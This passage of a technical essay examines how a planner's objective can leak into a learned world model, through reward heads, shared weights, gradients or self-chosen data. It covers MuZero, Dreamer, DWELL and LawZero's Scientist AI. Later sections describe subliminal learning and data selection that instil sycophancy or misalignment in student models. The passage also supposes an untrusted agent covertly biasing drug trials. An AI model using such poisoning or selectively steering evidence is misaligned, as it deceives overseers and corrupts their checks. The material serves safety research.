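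Without a planner, a model trained only to predict the results of actions does not choose actions. V-JEPA 2's predictor, for example, takes an action as input, so without the search and the goal photograph, nothing determines which action to take.

This difference depends on what the model predicts, and training only for accuracy doesn't ensure it. If the record includes people's decisions, a model trained to predict the record will learn to predict those decisions too. Developers can then have it act by carrying out whatever it predicts a person would do, which is how an imitation policy such as Octo works. MuZero's policy output is also trained by imitation, to match the results of MuZero's own search.

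### Forecasting its own play

A position's value depends on how someone will play from it. On the drive home, the junction is worth −16 to a driver who will take the bridge and −18 to one who always takes the ring road. MuZero's value targets come from games it played and, in Atari, also from its own search, so its value output is partly a forecast of its own future choices.

The value loss trains the network to predict how games will turn out, not to make them turn out well. If MuZero reliably throws away a winning position, the network that predicts the defeat gets the lowest loss. The predictions do affect later play, since the search steers towards positions with high predicted values, but predicting a better result doesn't in itself reduce the loss on a stored game.

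The targets can still introduce some outcome bias. In Atari, discounting reduces the search's estimate by only 3% in each target. Suppose two roads both take 16 minutes, and the network's estimate for each is independently, with equal probability, either two minutes too long or two minutes too short. A search that used the shorter estimate would predict 14 minutes three times out of four and 18 minutes otherwise, or 15 on average. The target would be a minute too short, and the network would learn to reproduce that bias.

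MuZero's search reduces this overestimation by averaging over all its visits, and the real rewards in later targets counteract it. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* also links overestimation to updates that favour high values with large errors, and says a more stable update should reduce it. Board-game values and all reward predictions avoid this bias because their targets come directly from the game.

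MuZero therefore clearly shows task-selected content and built-in choice, and its Atari value targets are a possible but indirect source of outcome bias. The first two effects follow from what the loss trains the network to predict. Outcome bias would come from errors in the labels, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues' loss directly trains the model to have it.

Developers who wanted to keep MuZero's model but not its preferences could discard the policy output. The value output would be harder to reuse. If they gave the model to a new selector that played differently, its values would still predict how the game would end with the old selector playing, even if both selectors had the same goal.

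## Do gradients bring the selector's objective back into the model?

A model trained only for accuracy has no policy output to discard and no value output tied to an old selector. Many researchers have still tried to reconnect the model's training to the selector's goal, because better forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions.

### Why researchers reconnected the two

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between the model's training loss, which measures likelihood, and the planner's goal, which is reward. For 1,000 trained models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they compared each model's likelihood score with the reward a planner earned using it.

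Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs tended to earn more reward. This trend weakened as the test data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear relationship on data from the whole range. In Cart Pole, the planner's reward peaked at a very different point in training from the model's accuracy on unseen data.

They then attacked one Cart Pole model. Before the attack, its planner earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the reward while heavily penalizing any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly.

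This supports their complaint about likelihood. It also shows that a steady likelihood score isn't proof that the model is free of the selector's objective, because a change too small to hurt that score can nearly halve the reward. The attack used an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and builds on the best. It needed no gradient from the reward, so a stop-gradient would not have prevented it.

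As a remedy, Lambert and his co-authors proposed weighting the accuracy loss. A training example on the expert's path gets full weight, and the weight falls exponentially with distance from that path. Across 100 trials in Cart Pole, this helped when training data were scarce but made results more variable when data were plentiful. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which is rarely possible.

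No reward appears in that loss, but the expert's path depends on the reward, so the weights reflect the objective. However, they depend on the situation, not its outcome. Counting every rush-hour evening twice leaves the app's rush-hour forecast at the recorded frequency of lifts, whereas counting evenings without a lift twice made it too optimistic. Weighting by situation therefore changes what a small network learns well, but it doesn't bias its errors towards good outcomes.

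Accuracy is enough in theory. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on how far a policy's return in the model can be from its real return:

|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ [√2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)²] · (√ε_model + 2√ε_π)

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, ε_model limits the model's average Kullback–Leibler error on the recorded behaviour, and ε_π limits how far the policy π departs from that behaviour. With γ at 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 R_max. Even if the policy matches the recorded behaviour exactly, guaranteeing an error below 10 R_max requires an ε_model below about 5 × 10⁻⁷. No network of limited size gets near this on a complicated task.

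Wei and his co-authors sort 46 papers on the mismatch into four families:

- Distribution correction adjusts for training data that come from an inaccurate model or an outdated policy.
- Control-as-inference derives the objectives of the model and the policy from a single problem in probability.
- Value equivalence, the most common family, trains the model to get values right.
- Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the calculation that training differentiates, so one objective can adjust both the policy and the model.

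They also argue against the premise. From a Bayesian point of view, learning from single steps is already optimal because it preserves all the information a planner could use. But the planner would then have to account for all remaining uncertainty about the world, which is generally intractable. On this view, the mismatch comes from limited networks and planners, not from training the two separately.

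Newer work also finds fault with the selector. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, argue that even highly accurate models can produce weak policies, because developers usually train the value function on the actions of a simple policy and then let a search consult it about different actions. They bound the resulting error in one value update by

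γ · (largest value) · √(2 D)

where D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all states, between the search's choices and the simple policy's. If values run up to 100 and γ is 0.99, a D of only 0.02 allows an error of about 20. The search then seeks out the overrated actions. Their remedy keeps the search close to the actions in the data. Across model sizes from 1.7 million to 340 million parameters, its performance in multi-task training on recorded data rose steadily, and it clearly beat TD-MPC2, a leading method that plans with a search.

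*RoboJEPA* found that planning improved steadily with compute once the model was trained to predict ten steps ahead, with no reward in the loss. The case for training the model on the selector's objective is therefore weaker than it looked in 2020, though many current systems still do it.

### Reward and value heads on a shared encoder

Gradients most often bring the selector's objective into the model through a head, a small output network that takes the model's internal state as input. If a reward head and an image decoder use the same state, errors from both change the encoder that produced it.

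Suppose the navigation app's encoder can store only one number per evening. River traffic and road delay vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. A decoder reconstructs both with a squared-error loss, and a reward head predicts the driver's reward, which depends only on road delay. Storing river traffic gives a reconstruction loss of 1 and a reward loss of 1. Storing road delay gives a reconstruction loss of 4 and a reward loss of 0. If the reward loss has weight β, the totals are 1 + β and 4, so the encoder should store river traffic when β is below 3 and road delay when it is above 3. Storing a blend of the two never gives a lower total loss.

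With a stop-gradient between the encoder and the reward head, β no longer affects what the encoder learns. In this example, the encoder stores river traffic whatever the value of β. The reward head learns nothing useful from that, so it has to predict the average reward every evening. The stop-gradient thus keeps reward gradients from changing what the model stores, but the selector does worse if reconstruction gives low priority to the facts the task needs.

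Even without the stop-gradient, the head doesn't bias the model towards optimistic predictions, because its loss, like MuZero's, penalises both overestimates and underestimates. The gradient does affect which facts the encoder stores, so the task influences what the model represents. A value head works the same way, except that its labels may already be too high, as they can be in MuZero's Atari training.

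### What the reward gradient does in Dreamer

Dreamer has an image decoder and a reward head on one internal state. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give the loss of its third version for each time step as

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x) − ln p(r) − ln p(c)

L_dyn = max(1, D_KL[ sg(q) ‖ p_z ])

L_rep = max(1, D_KL[ q ‖ sg(p_z) ])

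In L_pred, x is the screen, r is the reward and c is whether the game continues. The encoder takes the current screen as input and outputs q, a distribution over internal states. The dynamics predictor outputs p_z, a prediction of q made without the current screen.

The two stop-gradients have nothing to do with the selector. L_dyn moves the guess towards the encoding, and L_rep moves the encoding towards the guess at a tenth of the strength. Without this difference, the encoder could make the future easy to predict by storing very little about the screen. The maximum with 1 switches off each term once it is small. The stop-gradients therefore don't show that the model is free of the task, and the reward term −ln p(r) trains the encoder along with the rest of the model.

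The Google Research paper on Dreamer's second version describes the world model as "trained separately from the policy". That is accurate, but the model's loss included a reward term in this version too, so its training was not accuracy-only as defined earlier.

The developers tested the model on 55 Atari games, blocking one set of gradients at a time from shaping its internal state. Without the image gradients, scores fell in 51 games. Without the reward gradients, they fell in 22, rose in 15 and stayed about the same in 18. The 22-to-15 split could easily be due to chance.

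The DreamerV3 ablation covered 14 varied tasks, and reconstruction again mattered most. Hafner and colleagues report that reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks. They published learning curves for the ablation but no table of scores.

The balance between the loss terms probably explains part of this. In the second version, the image term adds up errors over 4,096 pixels, while the reward term covers a single number. *MuDreamer* (2024), which learns a similar model without reconstruction, points out that Dreamer's decoder forces the internal state to carry all information about the observations. Because the state already stores so much, the reward gradient has less to add, as in Vakalis's control task.

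The third version's ablation shows that value gradients are among the signals that shape its model, whereas in the second version they did not reach the model. They probably enter through the critic, the network that predicts future reward, because the developers now also train it on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3. Whether "Dreamer" is an example of separate training therefore depends on the version.

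### Mixed designs

EfficientZero adds observation-based training to MuZero. Its extra loss, the self-prediction or similarity loss, compares two internal states:

g(h(o_t), a_t) and h(o_{t+1})

EfficientZero trains the model so that its prediction after action a_t is close to the encoding of the screen that followed. This lets the network learn from steps without any reward. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over a short window, so the model doesn't have to predict exactly when a reward arrives.

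The reward, value and policy gradients still reach both h and g. They also prevent the kind of collapse that V-JEPA 2's stop-gradient guards against, because an encoder that gave every screen the same code couldn't predict varying rewards. Developers who cut those gradients would need another safeguard, such as Dreamer's decoder. EfficientZero's model retains more than MuZero's has to, but the selector's objective still affects what it retains, and its policy output still makes choices.

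On the Atari benchmark that allows about two hours of play, EfficientZero's mean score is 190% of human level and its median is 109%. DreamerV3's mean is 125% and its median is 49%. The comparison is poor evidence for the mixed loss, because EfficientZero also searches before each move, uses information about lost lives and resets levels early.

*FlowMPC* (Hamel, 2026) describes a robot system with coupled and uncoupled versions. A policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations proposes 24 of the 512 action sequences that a planner considers, and a world model predicts how well each will turn out. In the latent version, the dynamics, reward, value and imitation losses all train a shared encoder. The state-space version has no shared encoder, so each network trains on its own loss. Its dynamics network directly predicts the arm's next state and the next visual features.

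Each version did better on one task. Planning with the state-space model raised end-of-episode success at picking up a cube from 93.1% to 97.4%. Planning with the latent model raised it from 56.8% to 66.4% for assorted household objects. Hamel suggests that the harder task benefited from a learned representation and a longer horizon. The state-space model planned one step ahead and the latent model three, so the results don't isolate the effect of decoupling.

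The state-space version has a subtler connection to the selector through its visual features, which come from the imitation policy's encoder. Hamel trained that encoder first and then froze it. The dynamics network's loss measures only how accurately it predicts, but the features it predicts were learned to help a policy act. A stop-gradient can't remove that influence, because the frozen encoder no longer receives any gradient. V-JEPA 2's encoder was also frozen before the robot's predictor was trained, but no policy had shaped it.

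### Sending the return through the model

A planner's predicted return depends on the model's forecasts, so developers can calculate during training how the return would change if a forecast changed. They then have to decide which weights that gradient may adjust.

Let b be the probability that the app takes the bridge and p the forecast chance of a lift. The predicted return is

J = −b(10 + 20p) − 18(1 − b)

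Its slope with respect to b is 8 − 20p, which is 2 when p is 30%. Its slope with respect to p is −20b, or −16 when b is 0.8. Following the first slope makes the app take the bridge more often, which is the right choice at that forecast. Following the second makes the app forecast fewer lifts, though the bridge still lifts just as often.

Dreamer uses only the first kind of gradient. Its selector, the actor, is a network that picks each action without looking ahead and learns from sequences that the world model imagines. For continuous control, DreamerV2 sent the gradient back through those imagined steps but held the model's weights fixed. For Atari, it treated the imagined return as a constant and made actions more likely when they led to a higher return than the critic predicted. DreamerV3 uses the Atari method for all tasks.

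When the model is fixed, the actor learns from its forecasts, but the actor's preference for high returns doesn't alter them. The actor can still learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as any planner can. Removing the actor leaves a model with no policy output. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which describes the later Dreamer 4, includes a small demonstration of replacing the selector while keeping the model, in which a human plays inside the learned Minecraft world.

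If developers let the return adjust the model's weights, the accuracy loss limits the resulting outcome bias but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the app always takes the bridge and training subtracts 0.05 times the predicted return from the log loss. The forecast then settles at about 16% instead of 30%, and the predicted trip time falls to just over 13 minutes. The log loss rises only from 0.61 to 0.67. Eysenbach and colleagues' optimistic model has this bias by design.

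Training on the real return instead of the predicted one avoids this incentive, because an optimistic forecast doesn't help if the trip turns out slow. But it can also teach the model to compensate for flaws in the selector. For example, the planner that relies on the median trip wrongly picks a bridge that lifts on 45% of evenings. Training the forecast on real trip times would push the predicted chance of a lift above 50%, because only then does the planner switch to the ring road. The false forecast corrects this planner's choice but would mislead a different selector.

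The direction of such an error depends on the planner, so the error needn't favour good outcomes, but it still makes the model useless as an independent check. Lambert and colleagues reported in 2020 that methods of this kind were hard to scale to complex systems.

### One network as both model and policy

A stop-gradient protects the forecast much less when the forecast and the policy share weights. Suppose a network computes its forecast of a lift as σ(w) and its probability of taking the ring road as σ(w + u), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With w at −0.85, the forecast is 30%. Developers then fine-tune the network as a policy, and training lowers w by 0.5 because the ring road was slow that week. The forecast falls to about 21%, even though no loss scored it during fine-tuning.

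As with Bengio and colleagues' split objective, a stop-gradient doesn't protect a weight that both outputs share. Fine-tuning a world model as a policy builds action selection into the model. The effect on its forecasts is harder to predict and depends on which features forecasting and action selection share.

Freezing the shared weights is a stronger protection. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DWELL, which uses one pretrained vision-language model (a network that handles images and text) as both world model and policy. The pretrained weights stay fixed, and each role has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The system collects real experience, updates the world model's adapter, and freezes it. It then trains the policy's adapter on imagined sequences, so the policy's gradient never reaches the world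 model.

In DWELL, the reward's gradient might bring the selector's objective back into the world model. Li and colleagues write the reward loss as a function of the reward head's weights alone. But their algorithm updates the world model's adapter on a total loss that includes the reward loss, and they mark no stop-gradient on the state that the reward head takes as input. If the algorithm is right, the reward loss can shape DWELL's world model, as it can in Dreamer. DWELL also has no pixel decoder, although a separate loss ties its internal state to V-JEPA 2's encoding of the screen.

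DWELL solved 53% of its Sokoban puzzles, compared with 29% for PPO, a standard model-free method, on the same pretrained network. Averaged over five environments, DWELL succeeded 38% of the time and the best model-free method 28%, though that method was far better at navigation. In a variant where the world model had its own internal representation and a learned bridge translated it for the policy, success in Sokoban fell to 38%, with similar drops in two other environments. The results varied a lot between the three training runs, but the direction was the same each time.

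Sharing a representation therefore seems to help the selector even when the policy's gradient can't reach the model. But the two components can also share blind spots, because a fact that the pretrained network doesn't represent is missing from both the proposal and the forecast that is supposed to check it.

The pretrained network could also act before Li and colleagues added anything, with a success rate of 13% in Sokoban and 23% in navigation. Removing DWELL's policy adapter removes the skill the adapter learned, but the remaining network can still respond to a request for an action.

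### Which effects each route can produce

| Route | What a stop-gradient blocks | What it lets through | Possible effects on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss weighted by closeness to the task | Nothing, as there is no reward gradient | The weights themselves | Task-selected content |
| Reward or value head on a shared encoder | Changes to the encoder | Learning in the head | Task-selected content |
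| Policy head on a shared encoder | Changes to the encoder | A head that ranks actions | Built-in choice and task-selected content |
| Predicted return adjusting the model's weights | Changes to the model, if only the actor learns | The model's errors, which the actor can exploit | Outcome bias and task-selected content |
| Real return adjusting the model's weights | The same | The same | Task-selected content, and errors fitted to one selector |
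| Fine-tuning the same weights as a policy | Very little | Changes to every output that uses those weights | Built-in choice, with side effects on forecasts |

Outcome bias takes the most deliberate design to introduce, because developers have to let a return adjust the forecasts. Task-selected content needs only a reward head and an encoder too small to represent everything, and it can persist in a frozen encoder after the gradient that caused it has stopped. Closing all these routes requires separate weights for the selector, a model trained without reward or value losses, and an encoder that no earlier policy has shaped.

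## Does data chosen by the selector bring its objective back?

Even with separate weights and a reward-free loss, the selector can still influence the model through the training data, which its choices often determine. For example, a navigation app that learns only from its own trips gets data about the bridge only on evenings when it sends the driver there.

### Why the selector's choices cancel

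The best argument that this does no harm comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the record D holds experiments x₁ to x_n and their results y₁ to y_n, and write H_i for everything on record before experiment i. The selector picks x_i with probability s(x_i | H_i). If theory θ is true, the result y_i has probability p(y_i | x_i, H_i, θ). The probability of the whole record under θ is

P(D | θ) = Π_i s(x_i | H_i) · p(y_i | x_i, H_i, θ)

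To get the posterior, multiply this by the prior and divide by the same product summed over all theories. The s terms don't contain θ, so they are the same for every theory and cancel:

P(θ | D) = P₀(θ) Π_i p(y_i | x_i, H_i, θ) / Σ_θ′ P₀(θ′) Π_i p(y_i | x_i, H_i, θ′)

Data selection of this kind is ignorable, meaning that accounting for it does not change the posterior, because each choice depends only on what is already in the record. This holds whether the selector is greedy, curious or random, and even if it uses the model's forecasts, since those also come from the record.

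Suppose a driver crosses a bridge on nine evenings without a lift, is stopped by a lift on the tenth and never goes back. On the theory that the bridge lifts on one evening in ten, the probability of this record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039. On the theory that it lifts on half of all evenings, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001. If the two theories start out equally likely, the first has a posterior probability of 97.5%. The posterior would be the same if the driver had planned from the start to record exactly ten evenings.

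A selector would also have difficulty making the model believe something false, because no choice of experiment can move the forecast in a chosen direction on average. The app's first forecast of a lift is 30%. One more evening at the bridge raises it to 43% if the bridge lifts and lowers it to 24% if not, and 0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 24% is 30% again. The selector could instead keep experimenting until the results fit its objective and then stop, but the odds of success are limited. If the bridge really lifts on half of all evenings, the chance that the record ever favours the other theory by ten to one is at most one in ten, however long the selector continues.

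The selector does control where the model has evidence. If the bridge lifts on the app's first evening, the 43% forecast raises the expected time for the bridge route to 18.7 minutes. The app switches to the 18-minute ring road and never learns anything more about the bridge. If the bridge lifts on only one evening in ten, the forecast stays much too high. If the first evening is quiet, the app keeps using the bridge and its forecast keeps improving. The errors that remain therefore tend to be pessimistic, because the app tests its optimistic errors by acting on them. Even so, 43% is the right forecast given what the app saw, since in 83% of the cases that begin with a lift, the bridge lifts half the time.

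MuZero's larger errors away from its own policy fit this picture of a model that is sharp only where the selector looked.

### Choices that depend on missing information

The cancellation fails if the selector's choice depends on something unrecorded that affects the result. Suppose the bridge lifts on 30 evenings out of 100, and the driver can see the river from the office. On 20 of those 30 evenings, the driver notices tall masts and takes the ring road without telling the app why. The app then records 80 bridge trips with 10 lifts and learns a 12.5% chance of a lift. The bridge route appears to take 12.5 minutes on average, but a driver who never looked at the river would average 16.

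This is outcome bias, and it can arise without a reward in the loss or a gradient from the selector. The driver avoided bad evenings, so the record contains too few of them. The forecast is right for this driver, who will keep checking the river, but wrong for a replacement selector that doesn't check. If the app recorded what the driver saw, the choice would be ignorable again. The 12.5% forecast would then apply only to evenings when the driver saw no masts, and the app would have no evidence about evenings when the driver saw them.

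Leaving out results has a similar effect. Suppose someone deletes half of the evenings with a lift from a full record of 100. The remaining 85 evenings include 15 lifts, so the forecast falls from 30% to about 18%. The double-weighted loss produced the same forecast, because deleting half the lifts has the same effect as counting every quiet evening twice. Here the change is in the data, so an engineer who inspected only the loss would miss it.

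### Fitting a line to a curve

The cancellation also gives less protection if none of the theories is true. Suppose the truth is y = x², but the model can only represent straight lines through the origin, y = ax. The least-squares fit is

a = Σx³ / Σx²

Data near x = 1 give a = 1, and data near x = 0.5 give a = 0.5. Data spread evenly between 0 and 1 give a = 0.75.

| Where the selector looked | Fitted a | Prediction at x = 0.5 (truth 0.25) | Prediction at x = 1 (truth 1) |
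|---|---|---|---|
| Near x = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Near x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The first two fits are accurate only where the selector collected data. The choice terms still cancel, but all the remaining theories are false, and which of them fits best depends on where the data was collected. Collecting more data in the same place makes this worse. With 100 measurements near x = 1 and a measurement error of 0.1, the posterior for a is 1 ± 0.01. The prediction at x = 0.5 is then 0.5 ± 0.005, which is 50 standard deviations from the true value.

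If the model could also represent curves, as in y = ax + bx², measurements at x = 1 would show only that a and b add up to about 1. The prediction at x = 0.5 would be 0.5 if a = 1 and b = 0, but 0.25 if a = 0 and b = 1, so it would be uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

Whether the model overestimates or underestimates depends on the shape of the true function as well as on the selector. Suppose y is a reward, so the selector keeps returning to x = 1, where the reward is highest. The fitted line then overestimates the reward everywhere between 0 and 1. If the truth were y = √x, the same selector would get the same line, but the line would underestimate the reward. A model that is too simple makes errors where the selector didn't sample, but those errors need not favour the selector's objective.

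### Correcting for the choice

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem in active learning, where an algorithm picks examples for people to label. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) write that David MacKay noticed the resulting bias in 1992 but dismissed it on Bayesian grounds, citing the likelihood principle, which holds that data should affect conclusions only through the likelihood. Farquhar and his colleagues reply that the principle is controversial, and that relying on it here would require a model class that contains the truth.

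Their correction gives less weight to examples that the algorithm was likely to pick. If it labels M examples from a pool of N, the loss on the m-th choice gets the weight

v_m = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability with which the algorithm picked that example. Suppose it labels 100 examples from a pool of 1,000. A first pick that was five times likelier than under random choice gets a weight of 0.28, and one that was half as likely gets 1.90. The correction is exact on average only if every remaining example has some chance of selection. No weighting can recover information about places where the selector never looks.

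For linear regression, the weights brought the fitted line close to the one a fully labelled pool would have given. For a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters classifying handwritten digits, the weights made the results slightly worse. The algorithm prefers difficult examples, which makes the model's error look larger than it is, while overfitting makes it look smaller. In the neural network, these two biases partly cancelled out until the weights corrected the first.

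So a flexible network may not need the correction, but this doesn't show that it approximates the posterior well. Approximate training can fail even if the model class contains the truth. Suppose each driver abandons the bridge after its first lift and forecasts the recorded frequency, which is 1 divided by the number of evenings. If the bridge lifts on one evening in ten, these forecasts average about 26%. They would average 10% if each driver recorded a fixed number of evenings instead. Maximum-likelihood forecasts can therefore be biased when the selector decides when to stop collecting data, whereas a posterior stays calibrated over the cases that its prior describes.

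### A model built by exploring without a task

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, tested what happens to a model when its selector collects data without a task. Their agent, Plan2Explore, trains a Dreamer-style world model alongside five small networks that predict the encoding of the next image. The exploration reward is the variance of the five predictions, which is high in unfamiliar situations and falls as the networks learn. The agent doesn't keep seeking out pure noise, because with enough data all five networks converge on the same average. The researchers show that this reward approximates expected information gain, which Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design would also use to sample experiments.

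After exploration, the researchers gave the agent a reward function. The agent used it to label its stored data with rewards, then trained a policy inside the model without collecting new experience. After 3.5 million steps of exploration, it averaged 564 points on 20 simulated control tasks. Curiosity, an older exploration method, averaged 489, and data from random actions gave 342. Dreamer averaged 695, but it had received each task's reward throughout.

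To test how well data collected for one task transfer to others, the researchers trained Dreamer on a simulated cheetah with a reward for running forward. They used those data for three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer ran forward well but did no better on the new tasks than an agent with data from random exploration. Plan2Explore performed well on all four tasks and beat Dreamer on the three new ones.

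Dreamer's loss includes a reward term, so the data may not be the only cause of the difference. The result still matches what the cancellation argument predicts. A selector whose only objective is running forward collects little evidence about flips, so a model trained on its data can't be used to plan them. The selector's objective has produced task-selected content in the model, whether or not a reward gradient reached it. The experiment measured task scores, so it cannot show whether the model's errors were biased towards high reward.

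### Experiments chosen to test a theory

In Plan2Explore's tests, choosing data by disagreement usually beat random actions. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, found the reverse in simulated scientific communities. Their artificial world had 2, 10 or 30 clusters of points in 20 or 100 dimensions. Each simulated scientist ran an experiment by fixing a value on one dimension and observing the others. Its theory was a small neural network that compressed each observation into 3 or 6 numbers and tried to reconstruct the observation from them. The scientists shared observations or theories.

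The researchers compared seven strategies for choosing experiments. Confirmation picks experiments similar to ones the theory already explains well, and falsification picks experiments similar to ones it explains badly. Disagreement picks experiments for which two scientists' theories make different predictions, and novelty picks experiments far from all earlier observations. The other three strategies were random choice and two mixtures. In 9,060 simulations, the researchers measured how well the final theories reconstructed the scientists' own data and representative samples of the whole world. The table gives each strategy's effect on reconstruction error, compared with random choice.

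| Strategy | Error on the scientists' own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Theory-driven scientists collected less varied data. Their theories looked better because this data was easier to explain, but they were actually worse. Trying to confirm a theory gave the best fit to the scientists' own data but the worst account of the world. Giving each scientist up to 100 random observations beforehand did not change the ranking.

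These simulations violate two of the conditions for the cancellation. A network that compresses 100 dimensions into 6 numbers usually can't represent the truth exactly, and its training doesn't compute a posterior. The tests also favoured strategies that sampled the world evenly and, as the researchers note, gave no credit for specialising in one area.

The contrast with Plan2Explore probably comes partly from a difference in what counts as random. In the simulated science, a random experiment is a draw from the whole domain. A robot that moves its joints at random mostly collects data on falling over. On the cheetah's forward run, data from random actions gave a score of 0.78 out of a possible 1,000, while Plan2Explore's data gave 784. Plan2Explore also had a much larger network. Random actions still did better than Plan2Explore on 4 of the 20 tasks, including turning an object with a robotic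 finger.

A selector that favors evidence confirming its model can make that model look accurate on every result it has collected, and only a sample it did not choose will reveal the problem. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights for testing models, even neural networks, because overfitting no longer matters when the model is fixed.

### When exploration and the model train each other

Some recent systems deliberately let the selector influence the data. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST-WM, which faces a series of tasks. It builds a library of skills and picks the ones expected to reveal most about the hidden factors in a new environment. For example, lifting two cubes that look alike shows which is heavier. A skill is informative if it produces clearly different observations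 when a factor, such as weight, changes.

The model then learns from these data using DreamerV3's loss and a mask that keeps only part of the internal state. One added loss term trains the mask to keep what predicts the reward, and another discourages it from keeping too much. The policy sees only what passes through the mask. The world model from each task is the starting point for the next.

Here the objective enters through both the data and the gradients. The reward and the mask would shape the model even if the data came from random actions. If developers removed both, exploration would still produce data rich in whatever the skills were chosen to reveal. Feng and colleagues report that the resulting policies need little data to adapt to unseen tasks. This is useful for a robot, but checking the selector's plans would also require the facts that the mask discards.

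### Data made by another agent

So far, the selector has chosen what to ask about the world. Data can also come from another agent's behaviour, and may carry that agent's preferences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a surprising case that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the preference and, when asked about its favourite animal, could answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" although its training data never mentioned cats.

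The effect occurs only under some conditions. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the paper concentrates on open ones. The classic effect also doesn't generally carry over when the student and teacher are built on different models.

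*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a trait can carry over through data selection alone. The researchers started with 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with the preferred answer marked. Using Logit-Linear Selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, they had a small language model score how well each pair fitted a prompt describing either sycophancy or misalignment. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 3%. Training on these pairs increased the trait in every student model they tried, compared with the original model and with one trained on a random subset.

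The answers already existed, so the trait came from choosing which pairs to keep. That choice depended on the answers, and the other 97% of pairs were missing from the training data. This selection therefore breaks the cancellation in the same way as deleting half of the evenings with a lift.

These students learned to imitate answers or to prefer some answers over others, so the findings don't transfer directly to a model that predicts the results of experiments. A perfect predictor trained on the teacher's numbers would learn something about the teacher without coming to prefer cats itself. The student comes to prefer cats because the weights that produce its numbers also affect how it talks about animals. The same thing could happen to any network that approximates its target with shared weights.

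The researchers also offer a method for detecting such selection, SALVE, which searches for a written instruction that makes the model fit the training data better. On the selected pairs it found instructions that described the hidden trait, and on random pairs it almost always returned generic ones.

### LawZero's neutral data and a system that runs experiments

Bengio and colleagues list neutral data among the main assumptions of their safety argument. The prior and the dataset should be "purely epistemic inputs", and nobody should have chosen the data to steer the posterior towards a particular effect. They think that choosing data this way would be difficult, especially when text is recorded as reports of who said what, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They do not analyse deliberate attacks. The sycophancy experiment suggests that such an attack can be easy on ordinary language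 models, though it did not test a Predictor trained on reports of who said what.

Their formal setup assumes two of the conditions for the cancellation. The first is that at least one causal model in the class is correct, which they defend by allowing programs of any length. The second is that the posterior takes into account the selection variables, which state which fact became each observation. The paper treats these variables as exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the causal model determines them. This would be false of a system that chose its experiments based on earlier results, but the false assumption would do no harm if the choices depended only on the record.

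The 2025 Scientist AI design is such a system because the results of the experiments it proposes go into the dataset. The 2026 paper allows later observations only in a larger dataset for a later training run, so within one run, training gives the Predictor no reason to influence what data come next. Over several runs, however, the dataset increasingly reflects what earlier Predictors and their scaffolds selected for study.

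If a flawed Predictor misjudges which experiments are informative, it wastes effort but doesn't bias the next posterior, because its choices still depend only on the record. Vetoing a dangerous experiment in advance doesn't bias the posterior either, provided that the veto depends only on the record, but discarding a result after seeing it can introduce bias.

The scaffold is a more likely source of trouble, because any untrusted agentic model it calls may have information that the Predictor's dataset lacks. Suppose such a model is trying to get a drug approved, and proposes trials on patients it predicts will recover anyway, based on information that nobody records. Every result would be genuine and every trial would be in the dataset, but the next Predictor would overestimate the drug's benefit. To prevent this, the developers would have to record everything the model used to propose the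 trials, or assign patients at random.

Another requirement is that the data be informative. As the dataset grows, it must reveal as much about the true causal model as everything that could ever be observed. An app that gives up on the bridge after one lift fails this test, and so would a scaffold that ran experiments only for its current project. The ideal posterior would remain uncertain about whatever the scaffold had ignored, and a cautious guardrail could refuse to act there. A real network might not be uncertain, as the fitted line shows, so developers would need to test it on experiments that the scaffold did not choose. (Experiments whose results depend on the published forecast raise a separate problem.)

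## Can a predictor be rewarded for influencing what it predicts?

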